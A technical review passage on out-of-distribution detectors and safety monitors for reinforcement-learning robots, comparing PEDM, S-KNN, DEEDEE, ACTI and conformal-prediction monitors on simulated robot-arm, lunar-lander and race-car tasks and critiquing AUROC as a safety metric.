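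The supervisor also affects the record by intervening. When a supervisor stops the robot in front of a pedestrian, nobody observes what the robot would have done. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, and that assessors have to estimate what would have happened without it from the log, using a model that may be wrong. The 300 trips without an accident are therefore evidence about the robot together with its supervisor, whereas the university plans to operate the robot without one.

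## A robot-arm experiment on detecting unknown conditions

Past trips are weak evidence about conditions that differ from them, and no team should let a real robot injure people to collect better evidence. In a simulator, researchers can deliberately change the conditions and count the accidents. In 2024, Haider and colleagues did this with a simulated robot arm to find out what an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector contributes to safety. They note that earlier researchers had evaluated safe reinforcement learning almost exclusively in the training environment. Researchers who studied detectors had measured how well the detectors recognize a change, but had paid little attention to whether this prevents harm.

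### Three causes of the unknown

Suppose that a robot arm has learned to pick up a box and carry it to a marked point. The three causes of the unknown that Haider and colleagues distinguish would then look like this:

- Changes in the environment: after training, someone puts a much heavier box on the table.
- Lack of exploration: the environment stays the same, but the arm tried only part of what can happen in it. Very rare events belong here too.
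- Insufficient learning: the arm practised with the box in a certain position but never learned to handle it. Its network may be too small, or later training may have overwritten the skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Insufficient learning does not fit their own definition of an unknown situation as one that did not occur in training. The awkward position did occur, but the policy handles it badly. A detector that compares the current situation with the training data would therefore raise no alarm.

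The experiment concerns changes in the environment.

### What counts as similar to training

Under the strictest definition, everything that did not occur in training is unknown. According to an article from Fraunhofer, the German research organization where the experimenters worked, this replaces the question of which situations the agent can handle with "which situations does the agent know?" The strict definition is unworkable for the robot arm because the arm's state is described by a list of 25 decimal numbers. Such a list almost never repeats exactly, so nearly every moment would be unknown.

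Detectors therefore need a measure of similarity, and Haider and colleagues discuss seven. The simplest compares single states. If s is the current state and s′ is a state from training, the distance between them is

‖s − s′‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − s′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where i runs over the numbers in the list. For p = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. The measure ignores time and physics, so it would not reveal a heavier box lying in the usual place, any more than it reveals the campus robot's heavy parcel. It also depends on the units. With positions in metres and angles in radians, turning the box by 3 degrees counts about as much as moving it by 5 cm, unless the designers rescale the numbers.

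A second measure compares whole trajectories by adding up the distances at each time step:

d(τ, τ′) = Σₜ d(τₜ, τ′ₜ),

where τₜ is the state and action at step t. It can miss the shape of a movement. Suppose that the arm repeats a familiar movement 10 cm further to the left. Over 50 steps, the distances add up to 5 m. If the arm instead follows a familiar path exactly, except for one step in which it jerks aside by 50 cm, the total is only 0.5 m. The jerk looks more worrying, but the measure rates the shift as ten times as unusual. Haider and colleagues add that it scales badly to states with many dimensions.

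The third measure compares the processes that generate the states. If the training states follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the similarity of a new state s′ is its probability density,

p(s′ | μ, Σ).

With enough new data, designers can compare the old distribution P with the new one Q through the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ. Few environments follow such a simple distribution, so designers usually rely on the prediction error of a trained model f̂, as in the campus example:

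‖f̂(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖.

A heavy box increases this error once the arm tries to lift it. But the measure can miss a strange situation that obeys familiar physics, such as a box that starts near the edge of the table, if the model still predicts well there. (Haider and colleagues write the distances with a minus sign, as similarities, although their printed rule for raising an alarm only works without it.)

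They give less detail on the remaining four.

| What the designers compare | Two situations are similar if | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Properties such as friction and weight are the same | Somebody has to choose the properties |
| Meaning | They contain the same kinds of objects | No universal way to measure it |
| Expected reward | They promise similar future rewards | The reward is usually unavailable in service |
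| Task | They call for the same behaviour | Picking up and throwing boxes produce very different states in the same environment |

Comparing expected rewards has another weakness for safety, because a reward may not reflect danger. In the experiment, the arm lost one point for each time step the box was away from its goal, and no extra points for dropping it.

### The task and the five changes

The simulated arm has seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Farama's *Pick And Place*, the task's documentation, lists the 25 numbers in the state. They give the positions, angles and velocities of the gripper and the box, but not the box's weight or size. Each action has four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it. The policy chooses an action 25 times per second, and an episode normally lasts 50 steps, or two seconds.

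Haider and colleagues trained a policy for three million steps and then froze it. They ran it for 100 episodes in the familiar environment and 100 in each of five changed ones. They called an episode critical if the box fell onto the floor or more than 10 cm onto the table.

| Environment | Change | Episodes in which the arm completed the task | Critical episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | None | 99 | 0 |
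| Big box | Twice the size in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Heavy box | 20 times the weight | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere | A sphere replaces the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box position | The box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Moving box | The box moves sideways at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 |

None of the 100 familiar episodes was critical, but by the rule of three this only shows that the critical rate under familiar conditions is below about 3%. That bound is low enough to attribute most of the 198 critical episodes to the changes, since even the mildest change produced 12 critical episodes.

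The heavy box caused 30 critical episodes but only 18 failures to complete the task, so in at least 12 episodes the arm must have dropped the box and still delivered it, presumably by picking it up again from the table. With the big box, the arm failed in 86 episodes, and at least 34 of those failures were harmless. An engineer who monitored only the completion rate would consider the heavy box a minor problem.

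The box-position environment has the same physics as the training environment. During training, the box started at most 15 cm from the gripper in each horizontal direction, so the policy never had to start with the box near the edge of the table. If a team had simulated the whole table but happened to sample few positions near the edge, it would call the same condition a lack of exploration. Which of the three causes applies therefore depends partly on where the team draws the boundary of its training environment.

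### Three detectors

Haider and colleagues built one detector from each of the first three measures of similarity.

S-KNN (KNN stands for "k nearest neighbours") stores familiar states and measures how far the current state is from the nearest ones. It uses no information about how the box moves from one step to the next, except for the velocities in the state.

The second detector is an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier steps. It predicts the next few states and compares them with the states that actually occur. It does not take the arm's actions as input.

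PEDM, short for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model", predicts the next state from the current state and action. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) presented it in an earlier paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. In that paper, PEDM consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each network gives a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows. The best-performing score was the smallest of the 1,000 errors, so one good prediction was enough for the detector to treat a transition as familiar.

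All three detectors learned from 100 familiar episodes of the frozen policy, or about 5,000 steps, while the policy itself learned from three million. A state can therefore be new to a detector even though the policy encountered it many times earlier in training, when its movements were clumsier. Some alarms might concern conditions that were common in the policy's training.

To set each detector's threshold, the researchers recorded more familiar episodes and chose the value that accepted 99% of their steps. They could not use the changed environments for this, because a team has no data from unforeseen conditions. The 2023 paper shows that familiar data alone are a poor guide to the threshold. It tested PEDM with three thresholds: the average error on familiar data, the largest error, and 1.5 times the largest. It scored them by F1, which is high only if the detector finds most anomalies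 and most of its alarms are correct. On a simulated running robot, the average gave an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the largest error and 0.53 for 1.5 times the largest. On a pole-balancing task, the average did worst, at 0.62, while the other two gave 0.92 and 0.91.

### Scoring every time step

Researchers commonly evaluate a detector by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require a threshold. A detector gives each step a score, and raising or lowering the threshold changes two rates. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, defines them as

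true-positive rate = detected anomalies / all anomalies,

false-positive rate = false alarms / all normal cases.

The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

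Haider and colleagues labelled every step in the changed environments as OOD and every step in the familiar one as normal. The average AUROC over the five changes was 0.90 for S-KNN and PEDM and 0.89 for the LSTM. By this measure, the three detectors are good and practically equivalent.

The scores were lowest for the heavy box, at 0.76 to 0.78, and for the box position, at 0.73 to 0.83. The heavy box is hard to detect partly because the scoring counts the steps before the arm touches it as anomalies. The extra weight makes practically no difference to any reading during those steps, so no detector can rank them above familiar steps. To catch 95% of the steps with the heavy box, PEDM would also have to flag 87% of the familiar steps.

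High scores can also be misleading. Suppose that a sphere falls at step 31 of a 50-step episode and that an alarm after step 15 is too late to prevent this. A detector gives ordinary scores up to step 15 and, from step 16, higher scores than it ever gives in the familiar environment. It separates 35 of the 50 steps perfectly and guesses on the other 15, so its AUROC over many such episodes is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

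This detector never gives a useful warning. AUROC weights all anomalous steps equally, including those after the accident, when a sphere rolling away may be very easy to recognize as unusual.

### How early an alarm has to come

Haider and colleagues therefore measured when the alarms came. If the box falls at step t_c and the first alarm comes at step t_d, the buffer is

t_b = t_c − t_d.

A positive buffer is necessary but may not be enough, because the fallback needs time to work. Their fallback was to stop moving all the arm's joints. To measure how much time this needs, they replayed each critical episode from the same starting conditions and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on, until the fall no longer happened. This worked because the simulation is deterministic, so the same start and the same actions always lead to the same fall.

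| Change | Critical episodes | Preventable by stopping | Average buffer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 steps (0.51 s) |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 steps (0.75 s) |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 steps (0.65 s) |
| Box position | 12 | 11 | 9.9 steps (0.40 s) |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 steps (0.81 s) |
| All | 198 | 151 | |

Stopping the arm in time would have prevented 151 of the 198 critical events, or 76%. Excluding the moving box, it would have prevented 124 of 130, or 95%. The moving box travels half a metre in two seconds, so it can probably slide off the table on its own. In that case, stopping the arm is the wrong response, however early the alarm comes.

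The researchers then scored the detectors again, this time with the threshold fixed in advance. A detection counted only if the alarm came before the last step at which stopping still worked. Each cell in the next table gives the results for S-KNN, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order.

| Change | AUROC | Critical events detected in time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
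| Heavy box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Box position | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.81 |

For the heavy box, the detectors' AUROC values differ by only 0.02, but PEDM detected about four times as many critical events in time as S-KNN. Haider and colleagues attribute this difference to PEDM's model of the dynamics. S-KNN did best when the box started in an unusual place, which is visible in a single state. Teams should therefore choose a detector based on whether they expect heavy or misplaced boxes, and the average AUROC would not help them choose.

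### Which events the rates count

The paper does not specify whether the detection rates include events that stopping could not have prevented, but the printed decimals suggest that they do. For the sphere, 0.58 corresponds to 21 of all 36 critical events, while no whole number of the 32 preventable events gives a rate that rounds to 0.58. The other rates are also consistent with this reading. If so, unpreventable events already count as missed, and multiplying a detection rate by the preventable share would count them twice.

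On this reading, no detector could score above 27/68, or 0.40, with the moving box, even if it always raised the alarm at the first step. The LSTM's 0.32 is therefore better than it looks. Over all five changes, PEDM's rates correspond to about 122 timely alarms for 198 critical events.

The false-alarm rates are consistent with having been calculated over the changed episodes in which nothing critical happened. With the heavy box there were 70 of these, and S-KNN's rate of 0.40 corresponds to alarms in 28 of them. The AUROC scoring counts an alarm in such an episode as correct because the environment has changed, but the later scoring counts it as false because no fall followed. Both are valid, but the AUROC scoring tests whether an alarm indicates a heavier box, and the later scoring tests whether it predicts that the arm will drop the box.

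For the second job, the detectors provided little information. A robot could instead ignore its detector and stop at random at the start of some episodes, as often in each changed environment as PEDM raised false alarms there. It would always stop with the moving box, and would stop 56% of the time with the heavy box. If stopping at the first step prevents every preventable fall, this robot would prevent about 65% of critical events on average, and PEDM's average detection rate is also 65%. PEDM was clearly better than random stopping when the box started near the edge, but worse with the heavy and moving boxes, where many of its alarms came too late.

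Unlike random stopping, PEDM can distinguish changed environments from the familiar one, so it is still useful. A robot that stops at random would also stop in familiar episodes, where the arm drops nothing. It is less clear how often PEDM would stop in those episodes. A detector that flags 1% of familiar steps raises 0.5 alarms per 50-step episode on average. If these alarms were independent, about 40% of familiar episodes would include at least one, but the share is lower if they come in clusters.

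Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific". The high false-alarm rates support this, but the detectors also missed the deadline for more than half of the critical events with the heavy box, so "overly sensitive" overstates their ability to detect such events in time. The detectors were sensitive to changes, and a change that becomes apparent only when the arm lifts the box may leave too little time to react.

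### From timely alarms to a safer robot

The experiment measured the detectors and the fallback separately. The researchers did not run the arm with a detector that could stop it, so they could not count critical events for the complete system. A timely alarm probably prevents a fall, since it comes at or before a point from which stopping worked. But they replayed only the critical episodes, so the effect of stopping in the other episodes is unknown.

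The moving box caused no critical event in 32 episodes, and every detector raised an alarm in all of them. In some of these episodes, the arm may have caught the box before it reached the edge, and an alarm that stopped the arm would have let the box fall. The 122 timely alarms are therefore an estimate of how many falls the detector would prevent, and the falls it would cause should be subtracted from that number.

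A better fallback could change the results even with the same detector. An arm that catches a sliding box, or at least blocks its path, might prevent many of the 41 falls that stopping could not. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) later compared responses in a similar way on simulated robots that follow written instructions. In one set of 66 failures, 14 included a moment when the robot had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery manoeuvre, but in other conditions the same manoeuvre made success less likely. These figures concern completing a task rather than avoiding harm, but they support the view that engineers have to evaluate a detector together with the response it triggers.

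Haider and colleagues also conclude that the confidence argument needs a metric that fits the safety requirement. Average AUROC is inadequate evidence that a system meets a requirement to stop in time. Later benchmarks have begun to separate AUROC from timely detection, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) calls for measures of detection delay as well as AUROC.

### How far the results extend

All the figures come from one simulated task and one trained policy. Another policy with the same completion rate might drop the box less often because it grips more firmly or does not lift as high. The averages also weight the five changes equally. If a real arm had to lift heavy boxes far more often than it faced the other changes, PEDM's relevant detection rate would be closer to 0.43 than to 0.65, and S-KNN's would be closer to 0.10 than to 0.52.

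The researchers tested each change at only one strength, and a box 20 times the usual weight is extreme. Haider and colleagues (2023) compared weak and strong disturbances on four other simulated robots. When forces, weights or actions changed only slightly, typically by 1%, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to guessing. With strong changes it was between 0.85 and 0.96. Haider and colleagues accepted the weak result because the robots collected practically the same reward as before. This is reasonable if reward tracks danger, but in the later experiment the arm dropped the heavy box in 30 of 100 episodes and still completed 82. A safety team would need to know whether the arm already drops boxes at some weights where the detector misses the change.

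The theory behind the experiment assumes full observability, which is reasonable only while unmeasured properties such as the box's weight stay constant. The heavy box breaks this assumption, so a better detector may need another sensor, such as one that measures the force on the gripper. The simulator also gives the exact position of the box, whereas a real camera might lose sight of it behind the gripper, and the resulting prediction errors could look like a change in the physics.

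Another limit would remain whatever the task, because Haider and colleagues had to define the changes they tested. They concede that, strictly speaking, this made the five changes known unknowns. They treat the changes as examples of unknown unknowns because neither the policy nor the detectors had trained on them. In the terms used for the campus robot, the experiment tests conditions that are OOD for the policy but fully known to the analysts. It shows how detectors respond to these five changes, but provides no estimate of how often the remaining unknown conditions would resemble them.

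Another problem with publishing such tests is that later designers can adjust their detectors to the published changes. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating detectors on families of anomalies that their designers have not had access to. This would be a fairer test, but someone would still have to invent the anomalies. Haider and colleagues expect some unknown inputs to escape any detector in a complex domain, and recommend continually updating the policy and the detector with operational data. Each update would require new evidence that the detector still raises the alarm in time.

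## Experiments comparing detectors and measuring where controllers fail

The robot-arm experiment compared three detectors on one task, while other researchers have compared more detectors on more simulated machines. In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues introduced a detector that Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, call the first practical OOD detector for reinforcement learning. It scores a state by how uncertain the agent is about its actions there, because uncertainty from lack of data should be highest where training data were sparse. In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, which is based on learned dynamics and was one of the three detectors in the robot-arm experiment. Many later researchers have tried to outperform PEDM. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues introduced DEXTER, which calculates 794 statistics for each short stretch of each sensor's readings.

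### Nine anomalies in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench*, released in July 2026, is a software framework for comparing detectors. Its first results come from one environment, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on the moon. The state consists of eight numbers that describe the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. At each step, the policy fires one of three engines or none.

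The researchers froze a single trained policy and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights. They then recorded 20 flights with each of nine anomalies. Every anomaly began at step 166 of 500 and lasted until the end. The researchers created five of the anomalies by altering the readings after the flight. They applied the other four during the flight, because faults such as a bad engine change where the lander goes next.

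| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay of its alarm, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading has random errors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Some readings swap places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | Density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
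| Stuck actuator | The lander repeats an old action | Density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Dynamics scaling | Every movement is 2.2 times as large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Observation delay | Readings are up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

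"Time-series features" compares averages, spreads and similar statistics of recent readings with those of normal flights. "Density" measures how common similar states were in those flights. PEDM had the highest average AUROC over the nine anomalies, at 0.874, followed by time-series features at 0.839 and density at 0.730. The other five detectors scored between 0.495 and 0.720.

Delayed readings are hard to detect because each one is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. A detector could detect the mismatch only by comparing readings with recent actions or movements.

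The low score for the main-engine anomaly is more surprising, because the researchers expected detectors that use the action, such as PEDM, to receive a clear signal whenever the engine fired. The labels may explain part of the low score, as with the heavy box, because the researchers also labeled steps as anomalous when the main engine was off and the lander moved normally. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps, a detector that recognized all of those steps and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of only 0.625.

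As with the robot arm, a high AUROC did not mean an early alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC but the longest average delay, 272 steps out of a possible 334. With the main-engine anomaly, it raised no alarms in 20 flights. Its threshold was the highest score from a separate set of normal data, and few anomalous scores exceeded that. For dynamics scaling, time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, slightly lower than PEDM's, but raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, so a team that needs to stop a machine in time would prefer them.

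### Scores that rise with time

A detector that ignores the lander and outputs only the current step number would get a perfect AUROC of 1 if researchers compared the late steps of a flight with its early ones. All anomalous steps come after step 165, so they would all score higher than the normal steps before them.

A fairer comparison needs a second flight with the same random seed but no anomaly. The researchers compare the anomalous flight's scores from step 166 onwards with the normal flight's scores at the same steps. The clock gives identical scores in both flights, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. They call the normal flight's scores "matched-time negatives", and all AUROC values in the table above use them.

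One of the eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, detected little more than elapsed time. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared late steps with early ones, but fell to 0.539 when they matched the steps. On flights with no anomaly, it still separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM still worked with matched steps, although its AUROC fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

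Earlier results therefore need checking if the anomaly began partway through each episode and the researchers used the steps before it as the normal data. The robot-arm experiment did not have this problem because its changes were present from the first step and its normal data came from separate episodes. Matching is difficult outside a simulator because nobody can repeat a real trip exactly without the anomaly.

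### Two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari and colleagues wanted to know how much of DEXTER is necessary. Their detector, DEEDEE, looks at each sensor's last ten readings and calculates only two statistics. One is the mean. The other measures how similar the latest reading x₁₀ is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = (x₁₀ − x₁)² + … + (x₁₀ − x₉)²,

and s and σ are constants that the designers choose. An isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees that scores points as unusual if a few random splits separate them from the rest, then scores each sensor's pair of values. DEEDEE averages these scores over the sensors.

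Suppose a joint normally stays at 5 degrees. If it moves to 8 degrees and stays there, the mean changes but k does not. If it instead alternates between 4 and 6 degrees, the mean stays at 5, but d rises from 0 to 20, so k falls. Reordering the first nine readings changes neither statistic. Neither statistic uses the robot's actions, so DEEDEE cannot directly check whether a movement was the right response to a command.

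Aljaafari and colleagues tested DEEDEE on a cart that balances a pole and two simulated robot arms. Some anomalies added noise in which each error depends on earlier ones, as when a sensor gradually goes wrong. Others changed forces, weights or actions, as in the tests that Haider and colleagues designed for PEDM. The table gives the average AUROC for each group of tests, calculated from the published results.

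| Anomalies | Number of tests | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | 12 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Noise in the states and actions | 12 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changed forces, weights or actions | 20 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The paper claims that DEEDEE has an average gain of about 5 percentage points over strong competitors. DEEDEE leads DEXTER by about that much in the tests with noisy readings, but by 2.6 points across all 44 tests. The paper also claims that DEEDEE beats PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy readings, but the published figures show PEDM ahead in one, 0.87 to 0.82. When the researchers severely changed the physics of one of the arms, PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of five tests, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

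Aljaafari and colleagues also claim that DEEDEE needs about 600 times less computation. In their timing test, DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, DEXTER in 20 minutes and PEDM in 4 minutes, so the factor is 600 for DEXTER but about 110 for PEDM. Fast training helps when a team must refit the detector after each update, but a robot in service needs fast scoring.

The AUROC values are less certain than they look. The anomaly began partway through each episode, and the researchers labelled the earlier steps as normal and the later ones as anomalous, so a detector that used only elapsed time would also have scored well. They also used 100 extra episodes to choose σ. If those episodes contained the anomalies from the test, DEEDEE benefited from information that no team can have about an unforeseen condition. Still, the results are a good reason to require that a new detector first outperform one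 this simple.

### Forward and backward predictions

A large prediction error does not always mean something is wrong. When a robot's foot hits the ground, the next state is hard to predict even in familiar conditions. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers as *OOD-RL-Bench*, tests a way to separate difficult movements from abnormal ones.

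Their detector, ACTI, has two models. The forward model gives the probability density of the next state s′ after state s and action a, and the reverse model gives the density of s when s′ and a are known. ACTI calculates the contrast

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a).

If a movement is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out. ACTI then compares i with its usual value at the same step of normal runs,

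z = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation at step t, and averages z over the last 20 steps.

The researchers compared 15 detectors in six environments, including a lunar lander, a walking humanoid and a version of the game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment because a result from a single policy may depend on that policy's particular behavior. With matched steps, ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

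The researchers also tested a control, ACTI-Forward, which has the same kind of forward model, calibration and averaging as ACTI but no reverse model. The difference in AUROC between ACTI and ACTI-Forward was −0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.001. ACTI-Forward also raised its alarms 2.2 steps earlier on average. Comparing forward and backward predictions therefore added no detection advantage, and the researchers recommend the simpler detector. They rightly caution that a non-significant difference does not prove that the two are equivalent, but the interval allows ACTI an advantage of only about 0.001, which would hardly matter in practice.

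They suggest two possible reasons. Comparing each score with its usual value at the same step may already remove much of the difficulty that the contrast was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same movements with the same actions, so their errors may be similar.

Most of the measured improvement came from ordinary parts of the method. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 at medium anomaly strength, and calibrating each step separately raised it by 0.009. Including the action added 0.010 over all strengths, although it had seemed to add 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no matched steps. Eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI itself, also distinguished late steps from early ones in runs without an anomaly. Small differences between detectors in older, unmatched comparisons may therefore mean very little.

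### What the controls leave open

The researchers chose the strength of each anomaly before running any detector, so they could not pick strengths that suited ACTI. They tested whether stronger settings changed the data more, and dropped combinations of environment and anomaly that failed this and similar checks. Of 54 combinations, 39 passed. Only four anomalies passed in all six environments: sensor noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator.

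These four anomalies are easy to detect. In the earlier lunar-lander results, the best AUROC for each anomaly averaged 0.978 across these four and 0.826 across the other five. The score of 0.958 therefore excludes the anomalies that were hardest to detect. ACTI scored only about 0.68 on delayed readings in the lunar lander.

The researchers did not follow their own recommendation to test detectors on held-out families of anomalies. The people who designed ACTI also designed the anomalies.

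The short delays need care as well. ACTI raised its first alarm 11.1 steps after the onset on average, and PEDM 12.5 steps. But the researchers had set the thresholds so that about 5% of normal steps would also raise an alarm. A device that ignores the robot and raises an alarm at random on 5% of steps would wait only

(1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 19 steps

on average, less than ten of the 15 detectors. (Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, with longer gaps between them.)

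ACTI needs 1.7 microseconds to score a step, while PEDM typically needs 222 microseconds and DEXTER 18 milliseconds. The robot arm in the earlier experiment chose an action every 40 milliseconds, so PEDM is also fast enough for it. In Breakout, DEXTER took up to 117 milliseconds per step, which would have been too slow for such an arm.

### Novelty and the task

In all these experiments, a detector scores well for noticing a change, whether or not the change matters. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should instead judge unfamiliar data by how it affects the whole robot and its task.

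They describe a drone that delivers parcels in a city. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar species is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree may cause a crash. At high speed, missing an obstacle in a single image may make a collision unavoidable, while a slower drone has more images in which to find it. The seriousness of an error therefore depends on the object, its distance and the drone's speed, which a score for how unusual the image looks does not include.

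Sinha and colleagues also want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together, because a fallback such as landing on a busy road could be worse than flying on. A monitor also has to distinguish occasional errors from persistent ones, since errors accumulate over time. A single unusual reading may be harmless, but darkness affects every image on a night flight.

Their paper contains no experiments, but the DEEDEE results support the argument. Light noise reduced the agent's reward by 1%, and strong noise reduced it by 50%. DEEDEE's average AUROC for detecting noisy readings was 0.84 with light noise and 0.85 with strong noise. Because it detected nearly harmless noise about as well as noise that halved the reward, its alarm gives little indication of whether the robot needs to stop.

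A reason to still keep novelty detectors is that a detector such as PEDM needs only data from normal operation, while a monitor for danger needs a definition of harm and a way to predict it. That prediction may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller. Whether a team should prefer a danger monitor depends largely on how well it can predict the harm in question, and collisions are among the easier harms to predict.

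### Predicting collisions instead of novelty

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built a safety monitor and present two case studies in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. In the first, a policy steers a simulated race car on a two-lane track. The researchers trained the policy with one other car on the track and tested it with up to five. In the second, a small car drives along corridors while some of its laser readings are missing or noisy.

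The monitor takes the car's last five states and predicts the next five. From these it calculates a safety margin,

ρ = (smallest predicted distance to an obstacle) − c,

where c is the required distance, 5.4 m for the race car. A negative margin means that the car will come too close. Since the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm when ρ falls below a buffer C, which depends on how large its recent errors were.

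A method called adaptive conformal prediction sets the buffer. Suppose the designers accept that the real margin is more than C below the predicted one in 10% of steps. The method keeps a target rate δ, which starts at 0.1, and updates it after each step:

δ_new = δ_old + 0.005 · (0.1 − e),

where e is 1 if the last error exceeded the buffer and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which makes the buffer larger. Each step without a miss raises δ by 0.0005, which makes the buffer smaller. Nine good steps balance one miss, so in the long run about one step in ten is a miss.

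This works without any assumption about how the new conditions resemble the old ones, which is a considerable advantage over ordinary conformal prediction. For T steps, the guarantee limits the average share of misses to

0.1 + 0.105 / (0.005 · T) = 0.1 + 21/T.

That is 20.5% over 200 steps and 11.4% over 1,500. If the monitor never raises an alarm, the same bound applies to the average probability of coming too close.

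But the guarantee covers an average over time, and danger is usually concentrated in a few moments. Over 1,500 steps, it allows 171 misses. If 15 of the 1,500 steps come just before a collision, the detector could miss all 15 without violating the guarantee. Even a 10% bound is very far from the university's limit of five injuries per million trips.

A large buffer causes many needless alarms, so the researchers also train additional predictors. The monitor saves situations in which its prediction was badly wrong, and each new predictor is trained on these to handle similar situations. The monitor then chooses the predictor whose training data best match the current movement.

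Lin and colleagues measured recall, the share of coming violations for which the monitor raised an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that a violation followed. With up to five other cars, a monitor that used its predictions without adjustment had a recall of 0.82. Ordinary conformal prediction raised this to 0.90, while a version designed for limited changes in conditions had a recall of 0.77. For the small car with five missing laser readings, the figures were 0.48, 0.56 and 0.45. The full method had higher recall than these alternatives in nearly all the cases tested, and Lin and colleagues report that the additional training recovered some of the precision lost to the larger buffer.

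The tests favoured the monitor. It received the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, even when the controller's laser readings were wrong. On a real car, a faulty sensor could give wrong data to both the monitor and the controller. The additional predictors for the small car were also trained on data from the changed conditions, so the results do not show how the full method performs the first time it encounters a new condition.

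The researchers also excluded runs shorter than 25 steps. Because runs ended early only in a collision, this removed the quickest collisions, which give a monitor the least time to respond. They excluded 33 of 100 runs with one other car on the track, as in training, but only two with up to five other cars. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of traffic, but the 33 early collisions show that the controller was unsafe even in familiar conditions.

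### Finding a controller's limits by test

Engineers can also change one property at a time to look for the conditions in which a controller fails. Lin and colleagues did this with a policy that balances a pole on a cart. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and simulated 100 runs of up to 20 steps at each setting. The policy performed well when the mass changed, but did worse as gravity increased and within a certain range of pole lengths. In many settings, the pole stayed safely upright even though the movements became very different from those in training.

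A detector also has limits, which may differ from the controller's. *OOD-RL-Bench* varied the strength of dynamics scaling in the lunar lander and measured how well PEDM detected it.

| Increase in the size of each movement | AUROC | False-alarm rate when PEDM catches 95% of anomalous steps |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 30% | 0.714 | 0.564 |
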